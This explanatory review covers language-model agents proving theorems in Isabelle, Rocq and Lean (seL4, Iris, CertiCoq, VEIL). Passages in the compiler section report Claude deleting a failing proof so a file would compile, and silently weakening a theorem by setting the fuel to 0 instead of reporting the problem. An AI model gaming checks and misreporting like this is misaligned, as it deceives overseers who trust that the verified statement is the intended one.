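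| Method | Theorems proved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Selene | 156 | 5.6% |
| Standard tactics | 164 | 5.9% |
| FVEL | 219 | 7.8% |
| Sledgehammer alone | 1,124 | 40.3% |
| Step search, Qwen3 1.7B | 1,965 | 70.4% |
| Step search, Mistral 7B | 2,167 | 77.6% |

The paper's numbers aren't entirely consistent. Its failure analysis lists 692 unproved theorems, which would put the best success rate at about 76%. Most of the system's successful proofs took less than ten minutes, but the average was 139 minutes, and about a fifth took more than two hours, even though all methods supposedly had a limit of two hours per theorem. Under a strict two-hour limit, the success rate would be about 63%, still far above Sledgehammer's.

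The larger model proved 69.8% of the theorems in the harder test set and 79.8% of those in the validation set, which is one of the two random sets. Sledgehammer alone did about equally well on both, so training on theorems from the same parts of the project seems to help the model. Most of its ability still carries over to parts it hasn't seen.

The models could also have been trained on seL4's public proofs before fine-tuning. He and colleagues found little similarity between the generated proofs and the human ones, especially for long proofs. Even among proofs of one or two lines, only 16.7% were identical to the human ones. Without fine-tuning, the models proved almost nothing, so memorization of the published proofs can't explain much of the result.

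Small models can prove seL4 theorems without working step by step, despite FVEL's low score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on explanations of individual steps, then had it write whole proofs. It proved 51.67% of 660 important seL4 theorems. The test set was different from FVEL's, and the model received relevant definitions and lemmas with each theorem, which can be a large hint. In the paper's worked example, it received one definition and one lemma, and its proof used both.

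### What each part contributes

To separate the effects of the components, He and colleagues tested several variants on 200 randomly chosen theorems. They replaced the fine-tuned model with DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger general-purpose model, and added the other parts one at a time:

| Variant | Success rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek with tree search | 12.5% |
| The same, with retrieval | 33.0% |
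| The same, with Sledgehammer | 52.0% |
| Fine-tuned model with tree search and Sledgehammer | 70.0% |

Retrieval, which adds relevant lemmas and steps from similar proof states to the prompt, raised DeepSeek's success rate by 20 percentage points, much more than tree search had. This fits the failures on the `cap_swap` theorem, where the models lacked information about the project's lemmas and how to use its tactics.

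Fine-tuning supplies the same kind of knowledge. With tree search but no Sledgehammer, fine-tuning raised the share of theorems proved from 0.0% to 59.8% for Mistral and from 0.1% to 57.1% for Qwen3. Mistral, the larger model, reached 77.6% in the final result with Sledgehammer, which suggests that Sledgehammer adds about 18 percentage points. Sledgehammer alone proves 40%, but the gain is smaller because the two methods can prove many of the same theorems.

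Retrieval without fine-tuning may be more practical for a project that changes often. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) searches old seL4 proofs for places where the proof state changed in a similar way, and shows those fragments to an ordinary model with no extra training. This improved on earlier systems by up to 26 points.

The repair and filtering steps matter less. For 77 theorems, the model initially proposed no valid step, and repair rescued 19 of them. Filtering saved time but did not directly raise the success rate. The tools found no counterexamples in most searches, averaging 1.3 per theorem overall and 11.1 among searches that had any.

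The system also worked on other Isabelle projects without further training, though its lead over Sledgehammer was usually smaller:

| Project | Theorems | Sledgehammer alone | Step search, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86 processor instructions | 86 | 32.6% | 65.1% |
| Floating-point arithmetic | 188 | 48.4% | 58.0% |
| Verified SAT solvers | 564 | 48.0% | 55.1% |
| Loop invariants (Code2Inv) | 399 | 12.8% | 22.6% |

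The success rate doubled on the x86 project, which is the closest to seL4. It rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on the others, so much of what the model learned appears to be specific to seL4 and similar work.

### Which proofs fail

The success rate falls to about 20% for the 393 theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines. These are about 14% of the theorems but nearly half of the failures. The theorems the system proved account for 36.2% of the total length of the benchmark's human proofs, compared with 15.0% for those Sledgehammer proved. These figures imply that the human proofs averaged about three lines for the theorems the system proved and at least 16 for those it missed.

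This suggests that He and colleagues were generous in estimating that the system would save 79.8% of the human effort of writing proofs. They gave the system the first part of each human proof and measured how much it needed before it could finish. But this calculation gives a one-line proof the same weight as a fifty-line proof, and almost all of the 79.8% comes from theorems that the system could prove unaided. Even with 90% of the human proof, it failed to finish 14% of the theorems.

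The system's logs record 7.77 million attempted steps on the 241 validation theorems it failed to prove, about 32,000 per theorem. Isabelle rejected 70% of these steps. Of the rejected steps, 61% named something that didn't exist, nearly always a lemma, and another 18% used a tactic that didn't fit the goal.

On the other two test sets, 72% of the failed searches went more than 30 steps deep, which He and colleagues interpret as a sign that the searches were making real progress when they ran out of budget. But depth is weak evidence of progress, because a search can take many plausible steps without getting closer to a proof. The scoring rule may even encourage this because it averages over the length of the path, which lets a long series of likely but pointless steps keep a good score.

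Some of the theorems may have been impossible to prove. In 23 of the 241 validation failures, the tools found a counterexample at some point in the search, and He and colleagues suspect that the benchmark had dropped a necessary assumption. A counterexample to a later goal could also arise because an earlier step turned a true goal into a false one, so only a counterexample to the original statement would show that the theorem could not be proved as stated.

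### What people had already supplied

Every theorem in the benchmark came from a finished verification project. People had already written the specification, decided which properties to prove, found statements that were both true and useful, and proved the supporting lemmas. The `cap_swap` proof is short because somebody had already seen the need for `set_cap_valid_objs`. Zhang and colleagues note that in new work, people often have to invent such lemmas, sometimes through several levels of decomposition.

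The step search can introduce some intermediate conditions of its own within a single proof. For a theorem about how seL4 handles memory faults, the human proof was one command that used five existing lemmas. The system found a 29-step proof that used none of those lemmas and introduced four intermediate conditions. Isabelle accepts both proofs, but the longer one may be harder to maintain because it depends on more details of the code. A benchmark that counts accepted proofs doesn't measure how hard they are to maintain, which matters for a project that updates its proofs whenever the code changes.

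For longer proofs, He and colleagues suggest that a large model could plan the proof and divide it into parts, while small fine-tuned models search for the individual steps. They did not test an agent that can inspect proof states and use Isabelle's tools by itself. Such agents have since handled much longer developments. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) reports that Claude formalised a recent result in financial mathematics in three weeks, writing more than 100,000 lines of Isabelle with live access to the proof state. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

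## Iris: an agent that writes and repairs whole proofs

The seL4 search uses a small model to generate one proof step at a time, while the surrounding program controls the strategy. Aria, which Kan and colleagues presented in July 2026, instead gives a whole lemma to a general-purpose coding agent. The agent chooses its own approach and writes a complete proof, and Aria sends back errors for it to repair until the proof checker accepts the result. Aria proved all 4,864 lemmas that Kan and colleagues tested it on, most of them from Iris, a library for verifying concurrent programs.

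### A logic for programs that share memory

Iris is a framework for proving that programs are correct when several threads run at once and share memory. Researchers at the German institute MPI-SWS and at Aarhus University released it in 2015, and it has since grown into a large Rocq library. Its best-known application is RustBelt, a proof that the Rust language keeps its safety guarantees even though its standard library contains code marked as unsafe.

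Iris builds on separation logic, in which a claim about memory is also a claim of ownership. `l ↦ 5` means location l holds 5 and a thread with this claim owns l. `P ∗ Q` means memory splits into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one and Q true of the other. If a thread has `l ↦ 5 ∗ k ↦ 7`, then l and k are different locations, so writing to l can't change k. A proof about one thread can therefore ignore memory the thread doesn't use.

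Shared memory is harder because no single thread owns it. *Iris in Lean* (de Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a counter that several threads can increment. A thread reads the current value n, then tries to replace it with n + 1 in an indivisible operation that works only if the counter still holds n. If another thread has changed the counter in the meantime, the operation fails and the first thread starts again.

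The proof places the counter in an invariant, a claim that must hold before and after every indivisible step of every thread. It also uses ghost state, which is bookkeeping that exists only in the proof. One ghost number always equals the counter's value. Threads can hold ghost receipts showing that the counter has reached at least n, and a receipt stays valid whatever the other threads do, because the counter never goes down. If a thread holds a receipt for 5, that is enough to prove that its next read will return 5 or more, without checking every order in which the threads might run.

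Kan and colleagues say that a single non-trivial Iris lemma can take an expert hours or even days, because the proof must cover every way threads can interleave and the next step is hard to infer from the goal. Many lemmas in the library are much easier. The four core modules define the kinds of ghost state, the connectives such as `∗`, the invariants, and the rules that relate code to specifications. They include many simple structural facts, and the fastest of these proofs took Aria under nine seconds.

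### The agent and its harness

The agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training in Rocq. Kan and colleagues deleted the human proof of each target lemma but left its statement and the surrounding definitions. They also cut off the agent's access to the internet and to the project's version history, where it could have found the deleted proofs. The prompt gave only the lemma's name. The agent read the file to find the statement, looked up the definitions and earlier lemmas it needed, and wrote a proof into the file.

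The harness can block an action before it happens. It blocks any edit that adds a placeholder, an axiom or a new import, and any shell command that deletes files or builds the project. It bans builds because a badly chosen build command can leave stale files that make every later check fail until a person clears them.

After each turn, the harness checks the file with Rocq and confirms that the target lemmas are unchanged. If a step fails or runs past the 300-second limit, the agent gets the error and the open goal and tries again. It can retry up to 30 times before the lemma counts as a failure.

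The agent retries a lemma within one conversation, or session, and continues that session into the next lemmas in the file, because neighbouring lemmas often share definitions and proof ideas. The session ends after six lemmas or at the end of the file, since a long history slows the model down and makes the relevant parts harder to find. Kan and colleagues call six a rule of thumb and report no tests of other limits.

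A separate agent then rewrites each accepted proof to make it shorter and easier to maintain. In one example, the first version handled each routine case separately, with a long run of identical `done` commands, where the human author had written a single `try done`. The rewriting agent starts with a fresh session and gets at most two rounds. Rocq checks every rewrite, and if the style is still poor after the last round, Aria keeps the correct proof anyway.

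### Results

Kan and colleagues tested Aria on four sets of lemmas and it proved every one:

| Project | Lemmas | Proved on first attempt | Most retries on one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris core | 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| Rust libraries | 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang | 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| Lean port of Iris | 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

The Rust lemmas come from RustBelt and cover library types such as `Mutex`, which lets threads take turns using the same data. reglang is a Rocq library about regular expressions and finite automata and does not involve concurrency. The Lean lemmas belong to three files that nobody had yet translated from Rocq.

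Proving the Iris core took about 380 hours of model time, or just over five minutes per lemma on average. The hardest core lemma took 4.7 hours. A reglang lemma about two-way automata took 5.8 hours but needed only four retries, so the number of retries is a poor measure of how much work a proof took.

Core lemmas needed 0.51 retries on average. The 884 lemmas that failed on the first attempt needed about 2,170 retries in total, so roughly two retries in five succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent 79.2% chance of success, the average would have been only 0.26 retries, and probably no lemma would have needed more than six. The lemmas that failed on the first attempt are clearly harder than the rest. With a limit of 25 retries instead of 30, Aria would not have had a perfect score.

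### Earlier Rocq provers

Earlier systems proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted. ASTactic, Proverbot9001 and Graph2Tac predict tactics with models trained on human proofs. Rango also works one step at a time, and looks up relevant lemmas and similar proofs before each step. COPRA prompts a general language model for tactics and backtracks when it gets stuck. PALM asks for a whole proof and repairs it by fixed rules, and Cobblestone breaks a failed proof into smaller problems. Kan and colleagues list these results:

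| System | Year | Theorems attempted | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTactic | 2019 | 13,137 from CoqGym | 12.2% |
| Proverbot9001 | 2020 | 501 from CompCert | 19.4% |
| Graph2Tac | 2024 | 2,000 from Rocq packages | 26.1% |
| PALM | 2024 | 10,842 from CoqGym | 40.4% |
| COPRA | 2024 | 118 from CompCert | 48.3% |
| Rango | 2025 | 10,396 from CoqStoq | 32.0% |
| Cobblestone | 2026 | 100 from CoqGym | 48% |

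CoqGym and CoqStoq are collections of theorems from open-source Rocq projects, and CompCert is a verified C compiler. None of these provers attempted the Iris core, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with Aria's. The closest comparison is reglang, a CoqStoq project. Rango and similar provers proved barely one in eight of its theorems, their worst result on any CoqStoq project.

*Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a strategy that people design in advance. It is based on the observation that a failed proof often contains parts that work. Rocq normally stops at the first error, so any correct parts after it go unnoticed. Cobblestone replaces each failing part with a placeholder, continues through the rest of the proof, and then treats each gap as a new problem.

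One of their theorems concerns a graph that stores a list of neighbours for each node. It says that if node i is among the neighbours of node j, then the graph has an entry for j, and that entry contains i. Cobblestone first tried CoqHammer, which does for Rocq roughly what Sledgehammer does for Isabelle, and it failed. GPT-4 then wrote a proof that correctly proposed j's list of neighbours as the entry and split the goal in two:

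1. The graph's entry for j is this list.
2. Node i is in the list.

GPT-4's proofs of both goals were wrong, but Cobblestone kept the split. CoqHammer proved goal 2 by itself. For goal 1, GPT-4 wrote another faulty proof, but its first step, which unfolded some definitions, was valid. CoqHammer completed the proof from there.

Cobblestone proved 48 of the 100 CoqGym theorems, but only 25 without CoqHammer. It proved 44 of the 48 in its first round, before it had started again on any of the gaps, so breaking problems down repeatedly added only 4. The method also depends on the model finding a useful split. When a long proof that transforms a single goal step by step fails, Cobblestone can save little of it.

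### The model or the loop

Kan and colleagues conclude that built-in strategies like this are unnecessary and even hold the model back. Their experiments can't show that, because Cobblestone's results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and Aria's come from a much newer model.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *RAIN*, running their agent and Cobblestone with the same model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, on 71 theorems from a recent Rocq library. The agent, also called RAIN, works in Rocq and has a repair loop much like Aria's, and its checks also reject altered statements, placeholders and new axioms. RAIN proved 68 of the theorems (95.8%), while Cobblestone proved 38 (53.5%), even with three times as long per theorem. With GPT-4, Cobblestone had proved 44% of a sample of 100 theorems from the same library. The newer model therefore seems to have raised Cobblestone's success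 rate by about ten percentage points, while switching to an agent added more than forty.

Part of that gain may come from using more tokens. RAIN averaged three million tokens per theorem on another benchmark, although the median was about 400,000 and an agent rereads much of the same conversation at every turn. Cobblestone with GPT-4 used about 52,000 tokens per theorem on the recent library.

Even with a good loop, success depends heavily on the model. On 100 CoqStoq theorems, RAIN succeeded in 89.8% of its runs with DeepSeek-v4-flash but only 36.7% with Qwen3.5-Flash.

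*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 200 proof obligations from C programs. The agent proved 120 when it wrote whole proofs and 119 when it wrote one tactic at a time. When the whole-proof version had to start again after every error instead of repairing its proof, it proved only 81. On 80 lemmas about Linux kernel code, the same change reduced the number proved from 48 to 24. This suggests that Iris benefits less from writing whole proofs than from keeping the good parts and fixing the rest.

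When Zhou and colleagues removed the open goals and hypotheses from RAIN's error reports, its success rate fell only from 90.9% to 88.0%. The agent can apparently work out most of what it needs from the error message and the source files, but this takes time, and RAIN was 27% faster with the full reports.

### Open-weight models

Organisations that can't send their code to an outside company can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Kan and colleagues replaced Opus 4.7 with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 40 Iris lemmas and left everything else unchanged. Both models proved all 40. Opus proved 72.5% on the first attempt and never needed more than three retries. Kimi proved 55% on the first attempt, needed as many as 24 retries, and took about seven times as long. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, also proved all 40. It needed about as many retries as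 Kimi but used two to three times as many tokens.

These 40 lemmas have short proofs. Kan and colleagues found that, elsewhere in the library, the open model often failed on proofs of more than about fifty lines even after 30 retries, while Opus could write correct proofs of more than two hundred lines. They give no counts, so the size of the gap is unclear.

Open-weight models did much worse in a pilot study from August 2026. Ryan, Erfan and colleagues (2026) gave six of them the same 100 CoqStoq theorems in *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* Gemma 4 proved 12, Llama 3.3 proved 8 and DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite proved 1. Qwen 3.5, Mistral Small 3.1 and GPT-OSS proved none. No model proved any of the ten theorems from reglang, or any of the 23 theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. Three of Rocq's standard automatic tactics, run without a model, proved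 7 of the 100.

But each model had only one attempt, with no error messages, no tools and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Many failures had little to do with mathematics. Qwen hit the token limit on 98 of its 100 answers, and 93 of DeepSeek Coder's answers contained syntax errors, which a harness would have reported back. The models were also fairly small, at 16 to 70 billion parameters. The study is good evidence that such models can't write Rocq proofs in one go, but it provides little evidence about what open-weight models can do in a repair loop.

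RAIN's results suggest that open-weight models can do well. With the open-weight DeepSeek-v4-flash, RAIN's success rate was only three percentage points below the 92.7% it achieved with OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.4. On the theorems that Zhou and colleagues used to compare costs, an attempt cost about 1.4 cents on average with DeepSeek and 52 cents with GPT-5.4.

### Whether the model remembered the proofs

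The human proofs of the Iris core, RustBelt and reglang had been public for years, so Opus 4.7 may well have seen them in training, and cutting off its internet access doesn't remove what it learned then.

Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial one-line proofs, Aria's proofs differ from the human ones. They don't report how similar the two sets are, whereas He and colleagues did for seL4. Even a clear difference in wording wouldn't rule out memorization, because a model could remember the main idea of a proof, such as which lemma to use or what to do induction on, and write the details differently.

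Their other reply is the Lean port, where the model couldn't have copied Lean proofs of those 72 lemmas because none existed. But the three files correspond to three files in the Rocq version, which do contain proofs. De Medeiros and colleagues, who developed the port, deliberately kept its proofs close to the Rocq originals. In their counter example, many of the tactics match almost line for line, with `iMod` becoming `imod` and `iApply` becoming `iapply`. The Lean result therefore doesn't rule out that the model translated Rocq proofs it remembered.

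For a port, knowing the original is an advantage. De Medeiros and colleagues used a group of language-model agents to translate another logic, for programs that make random choices, from Rocq to Lean. The agents completed a first version within a few days. The researchers then extended the logic to random real numbers, which meant replacing its mathematical foundations and reworking nearly every theorem.

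Proofs published after a model's release are a better test of memorisation. Zhou and colleagues used Parcas, a Rocq project that first appeared online in May 2026, five weeks after the release of DeepSeek-v4-flash. RAIN succeeded in 93.3% of its runs on 100 Parcas theorems, compared with 89.8% on the older CoqStoq theorems. Claude Code with the same model also did slightly better on Parcas (88.4% compared with 85.7%). Parcas may be easier, but if these agents depended on remembered proofs, their success rates should have dropped sharply.

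Cobblestone's results show at most a modest effect from memorisation. It proved 48% of the CoqGym theorems, which GPT-4 could have seen in training, and 38% to 44% of those in three projects that began after GPT-4's training data ended. Memorisation may have made Aria's proofs quicker to find, but it is probably not the main reason for its high success rate. Nobody has yet run Aria on a Rocq project that its model could not have seen.

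### What people had already decided

Aria started with a great advantage unrelated to memory. Every Rocq lemma in the test came from a finished project, as the seL4 theorems did. The file already imported every module the proof needed, so Kan and colleagues could ban new imports.

The definitions also stayed in the file. In the counter example, much of the creative work is finding an invariant that ties the counter to a ghost number. Once that invariant is written as a definition, proving that each operation respects it is much more routine. The test measured how well an agent can fill in proofs within a finished design, which is a large part of verification work but not all of it.

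Without some of this preparation, ProofCoder proved only 60% of its 200 obligations, even with GPT-6 Sol, a newer model than Aria's. A verification tool had generated the obligations from annotated C programs, and nobody had written reference proofs for them. Afonso and colleagues had picked the largest obligations in the collection and limited each attempt to 30 minutes, so some of the unproved ones may just need more time. Others may be impossible to prove, for instance because an annotation in the C program is wrong. A failed attempt doesn't show which is the case, so a person has to check.

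The way people divide an argument into lemmas also affects how often the agent succeeds. The three Lean files contain 72 lemmas, while the corresponding Rocq files cover the same material in 49 larger ones. Kan and colleagues ran Aria on both:

| Version | Lemmas | Proved on first attempt | Most retries | Average time per lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq | 49 | 75.5% | 4 | 149 seconds |
| Lean | 72 | 90.3% | 1 | 97 seconds |

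They conclude that splitting a development into smaller lemmas makes the agent's job easier. This is plausible, because an error in a small lemma puts less work at risk. But the proof assistant changed along with the size of the lemmas, and the Lean version also simplifies some of the underlying definitions, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from lemma size. The total time hardly changed, from about 2.0 hours for the Rocq files to 1.9 hours for the Lean ones.

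In both versions, people chose the lemmas before Aria started. By contrast, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a compiler proof that Claude Code developed from scratch under human guidance.

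## A verified compiler: new proofs written under human guidance

In the seL4 and Iris tests, experts had already stated every lemma. Someone starting a new proof must also work out which lemmas to prove, which can be harder than proving them. In February 2026, Paraskevopoulou guided Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, through a new proof about a compiler. The agent wrote almost 7,800 lines of Rocq in five days.

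### What the compiler theorem guarantees

A compiler translates the programs people write into code that a machine can run. If the compiler has a bug, a proof about the original program may not hold for the compiled one. A compiler-correctness theorem rules this out by guaranteeing, for every program, that whatever the compiled version visibly does, the original could have done too.

The compiler is CertiCoq, since renamed CertiRocq, which translates programs from Rocq's own language into C or WebAssembly. It works in a series of smaller transformations, each of which can have its own proof. The theorem for the transformation in this project is that if the original program finishes with some value, the compiled program finishes with a matching value. Two pieces of data match if they have the same structure at every level. Any two functions count as a match, so if a program returns a function,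 the theorem guarantees only that the compiled program returns one too.

The transformation puts programs into administrative normal form (ANF), where every intermediate result has a name. For example, `f (g x)` applies g to x and then f to the result. In ANF it becomes:

```
let a = g x in
let b = f a in
b
```

For each expression, the transformation produces a fragment C and the name of the result. Here C is the first two lines followed by a gap, and the result is named `b`. C[k] means C with k in the gap, so the whole program is C[b].

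### Finding a statement strong enough to prove

Suppose we want to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is a perfect square. In a proof by induction, we assume that the first n add up to m² for some m, and must show that m² + 2n + 1 is also a square. The assumption doesn't relate m to n, so the proof gets stuck. The stronger claim that the sum is n² is easy to prove, because n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². A proof checker can display the goal where the first proof got stuck, but it can't supply the stronger claim.

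The compiler theorem has the same problem. To prove it for `let x = e₁ in e₂`, we assume that it holds for e₁ and e₂. Translating e₁ gives a fragment C₁ that computes x, and translating e₂ gives a fragment C₂ that computes a result r. If the theorem covers only complete programs, the assumption about e₁ covers only C₁[x], which stops after computing x. It doesn't cover the compiled program, where C₁ is followed by C₂.

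The stronger theorem covers everything that could come next. For any continuation k, running C[k] must match running k with the result already set to the right value. k may not use any other new name that C introduces. The proof then takes two steps:

1. By the assumption about e₁, with C₂[k] as its continuation, C₁[C₂[k]] matches C₂[k] with x already set.
2. By the assumption about e₂, with k as its continuation, C₂[k] with x set matches k with r set.

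Together they show that the whole fragment works.

Claude left the continuation out of its first version of the theorem and added it after Paraskevopoulou pointed out the omission. Rocq could not have identified the omission. It can reject a proof, but a proof may fail because the lemma is false, because the lemma is true but too weak for induction, or only because the proof was clumsy.

### What Claude started from

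Claude had access to the whole CertiCoq codebase, including a finished proof for a related transformation into continuation-passing style (CPS). In CPS, each function takes an extra argument that determines what happens to its result. Human experts had spent several months on the CPS proof, which Paraskevopoulou and a colleague published in 2021.

Much of the experts' work was conceptual. The usual method matches each step of the original program with one or more steps of the compiled one. CPS adds function calls that the original program doesn't have, and these can leave the compiled program past the point it is supposed to reach, so it would have to run backwards. The experts solved this by requiring only that the two points behave alike, under a precise definition of "alike". Claude's task was to adapt this technique to ANF.

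Paraskevopoulou first asked Claude to finish a partial ANF proof of about 1,200 lines that a human had abandoned. Claude made some progress, then kept trying variations of the same failed ideas. Starting over with the CPS proof as a template worked much better. Claude stated the theorems, laid out the thirteen cases of the main proof with placeholders in the hard ones, and then filled the gaps.

| Part of the proof | CPS, by people (lines) | ANF, by Claude (lines) |
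|---|---|---|
| Main theorem | 2,243 | 4,755 |
| The choice of new names doesn't matter | 1,860 | 1,914 |
| The compiler's code matches its mathematical description | 763 | 864 |
| Theorems about whole programs | 428 | 250 |
| Total | 5,294 | 7,783 |

The later journal version gives lower totals, about 4,200 lines for CPS and 6,000 for ANF, but the ratio is similar. The ANF proof is longer partly because it had to deal with the fragments, which the CPS proof didn't, and probably also because Claude's style is wordier.

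The work took 90.2 hours from start to finish over the five days, and the agent was active for 62.6 of those hours. That time isn't directly comparable with the months spent on CPS, because those months included inventing the technique that Claude reused. Paraskevopoulou also didn't record how many hours the supervision took.

### The human interventions

Paraskevopoulou sent 114 prompts, while Claude made 6,538 tool calls and compiled proofs 872 times. Only one of the prompts was sent on the first day. In many of the later ones, Paraskevopoulou just chose the next task or told Claude to continue after it had stopped.

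A few prompts included mathematical ideas. One difficult case involved data with several components, such as the pair (y, y). Both components have the same name, which can hold only one value, but the proof treated them as separate values. Paraskevopoulou proposed a lemma stating that if an expression's result has a name that already exists, the expression evaluates to the value stored under that name. Components with the same name must then have the same value. Paraskevopoulou told Claude to make sure the lemma was true before trying to prove it.

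Paraskevopoulou says that no human wrote any of the proof, except that the author fixed two tactics by hand near the end of the third part. That part was conceptually the simplest, but Claude copied the whole CPS file and tried to fix the errors one by one, which took 132 compilations. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for "a similar file".

### Mistakes that Rocq could and could not catch

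Claude assumed that two variables could never have the same name. They could, so Claude could not fill the last two gaps in the main proof until it treated the case where they did separately. Rocq was an effective safeguard here because the proof could not be completed while it depended on the false assumption.

In another case, a file compiled only because Claude had erased the proof that was causing the errors. Paraskevopoulou noticed and told Claude to put it back.

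The most worrying mistake concerned programs that run forever. The CPS theorem covers them by giving each program a limited number of steps, called fuel. If the original program runs out of fuel when it starts with f, the compiled program must also run out for some starting amount f′ that is at least f. Compilation therefore can't turn a program that never finishes into one that does.

This method fails for ANF because the transformation can make a program shorter. Applying one variable to another takes three steps before compilation and two after, so with two units of fuel, the original program runs out but the compiled one finishes. Claude removed the condition f′ ≥ f and set f′ to 0 instead of reporting the problem. Any program runs out of fuel if it starts with none, so the new statement was true but useless.

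The change was discovered during work on the theorems about whole programs. Claude then explained why the method fails, and gave a counterexample when Paraskevopoulou asked for one. Most of the 50 prompts on the last day were about this problem. It remained unsolved, so the published theorem covers only programs that finish.

### Invariants that the model proposes

Models can also propose invariants themselves. Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, describes using OpenAI's Codex to repair a Rocq proof about a garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs. This collector sorts objects by age and can collect the young ones without scanning all the old ones. The original proof relied on the invariant that old objects never point to young ones, which became false once programs could modify existing objects. Codex proposed a new invariant, that every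 pointer from an old object to a young one must appear in a list that the collector checks. Wang decided this was the right condition and accepted it.

That decision mattered because the invariant is one of the final theorem's assumptions. A bad assumption can weaken the theorem, whereas a bad lemma inside the proof only wastes time. Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April 2026. Two days later, an audit showed that the specification of the C code still required the old invariant, so it excluded the programs that the new version was meant to support. The repair took 12 days and 415 prompts, nearly four times as many prompts as the compiler proof.

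In *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions*, Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues (2026) report a similar division of labour. They used Lean to verify a checker that prevents unsafe memory references in the programming language Move. The proof needed an invariant with 35 clauses. The AI proposed most of them when a case of the proof failed, and a person kept, reworded or rejected each proposal. The AI also tried to prove false statements, such as that all references in use at the same time must be connected. The researchers learned to ask it for either a counterexample or the missing clause.

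### Galois: starting from an empty repository

An earlier article, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, published on 16 September 2025, describes a formalisation done without a template. Mike Dodds, a scientist at the company, used Claude Code to formalise in Lean a 2009 paper on concurrent programs. He had co-written the paper but had forgotten most of the details. The article doesn't give the model version.

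Claude started from an empty repository, so it had to choose the definitions as well as prove theorems about them. One choice of data type made an important theorem false. To fix this, Claude had to rewrite several definitions and proofs, and it succeeded only on its second attempt, under close supervision. Dodds acted as a project manager, assigning each stage of a plan that Claude had written and stepping in when Claude got stuck.

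The worst mistakes were misunderstandings that caused no error in Lean. Claude often wrote them into comments, then relied on those comments when it returned to the file. Dodds needed experience with proof assistants to notice these mistakes and undo their effects. They were rare, but they took so long to fix that Dodds thinks the project probably took longer than it would have by hand.

The project was about half finished, with 2,535 lines of Lean. Roughly half of those lines were proofs, and much of the rest was definitions. Lean can't check whether the definitions match the paper, so Dodds was less confident in the result than in an expert's formalisation.

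### VEIL: mistakes in the definitions and in the paper

The cryptography company Succinct had the same difficulty with definitions in 2026, when it used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to check the main theorems behind its VEIL protocol in Lean. VEIL adds privacy to a type of cryptographic proof in which a prover convinces a verifier that a computation is correct. The verifier should learn nothing else, a property called zero-knowledge. VEIL's security depends on about 30 pages of mathematics that had not yet been peer reviewed. Dalal describes the project in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*.

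Claude wrote the proofs with little help, but the definitions and theorem statements needed dozens of rounds of human review. Claude couldn't find a good way to define an interactive protocol, so people designed that definition. It also repeatedly swapped the order of "for every" and "there exists", which is like turning "every lock has a key" into "one key opens every lock".

Another mistake made the cheating provers too weak. A security theorem should cover any prover that tries to cheat, but Claude defined cheating provers that lacked some of the information a real one would have when it responds. *VEIL*, the project's audit document by Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, represents each response as a function of the verifier's messages so far. If a definition leaves out one of those messages, the cheating prover has to respond without seeing it, which makes the theorem easier to prove but less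 useful.

The team found most of these problems only after Claude built a page showing each English statement beside its Lean version. Dalal recommends writing the definitions and theorem statements by hand and using the model only for proofs.

The formalisation also revealed a mistake in the paper that human readers had missed. The paper claimed that one protocol was perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning that someone without the secret could produce exactly the same distribution of messages, but the protocol allows a very small difference. This difference does not affect practical implementations.

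Dalal estimates that the human work took one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with about ten times for a formalisation by hand. Dalal never caught Claude adding axioms or taking shortcuts in the proofs, although Opus 4.6 had weakened a theorem in the compiler project. Succinct had told Claude never to change a definition or theorem statement without explicit instructions, which may have helped.

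### How much guidance is still necessary

For the compiler, the largest human contribution was the technique in the CPS proof, which existed before Claude wrote anything. During the project, Paraskevopoulou pointed out the missing continuation, suggested a few lemmas, and made sure Claude was still proving the right theorem. At Galois, the human expert mainly caught misunderstandings that Lean couldn't detect. At Succinct, people contributed most to the definitions.

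Later projects needed less guidance. Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (April 2026) reports extending the ANF proof to programs that never finish. GPT-5.4 with Codex was considerably better than Claude at this task, though the work was still frustrating at times. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026), Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou had agents verify the compiled code of 35 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). Of the nine contracts they measured in detail, four needed only the initial prompt, and the other five needed a handful of human inputs.

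*CompCert4Lean* describes a much larger project from November 2026, in which one expert directed parallel agents that translated the core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. All 4,908 proof obligations were proved. The paper reports that the expert could concentrate on organising the work instead of solving technical problems.

These projects required less invention than writing a proof without a precedent. The smart-contract agents had a 49,000-line library and a fixed form of theorem to prove, and CompCert's human developers had already found its invariants. But agents have planned a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without this kind of guidance.

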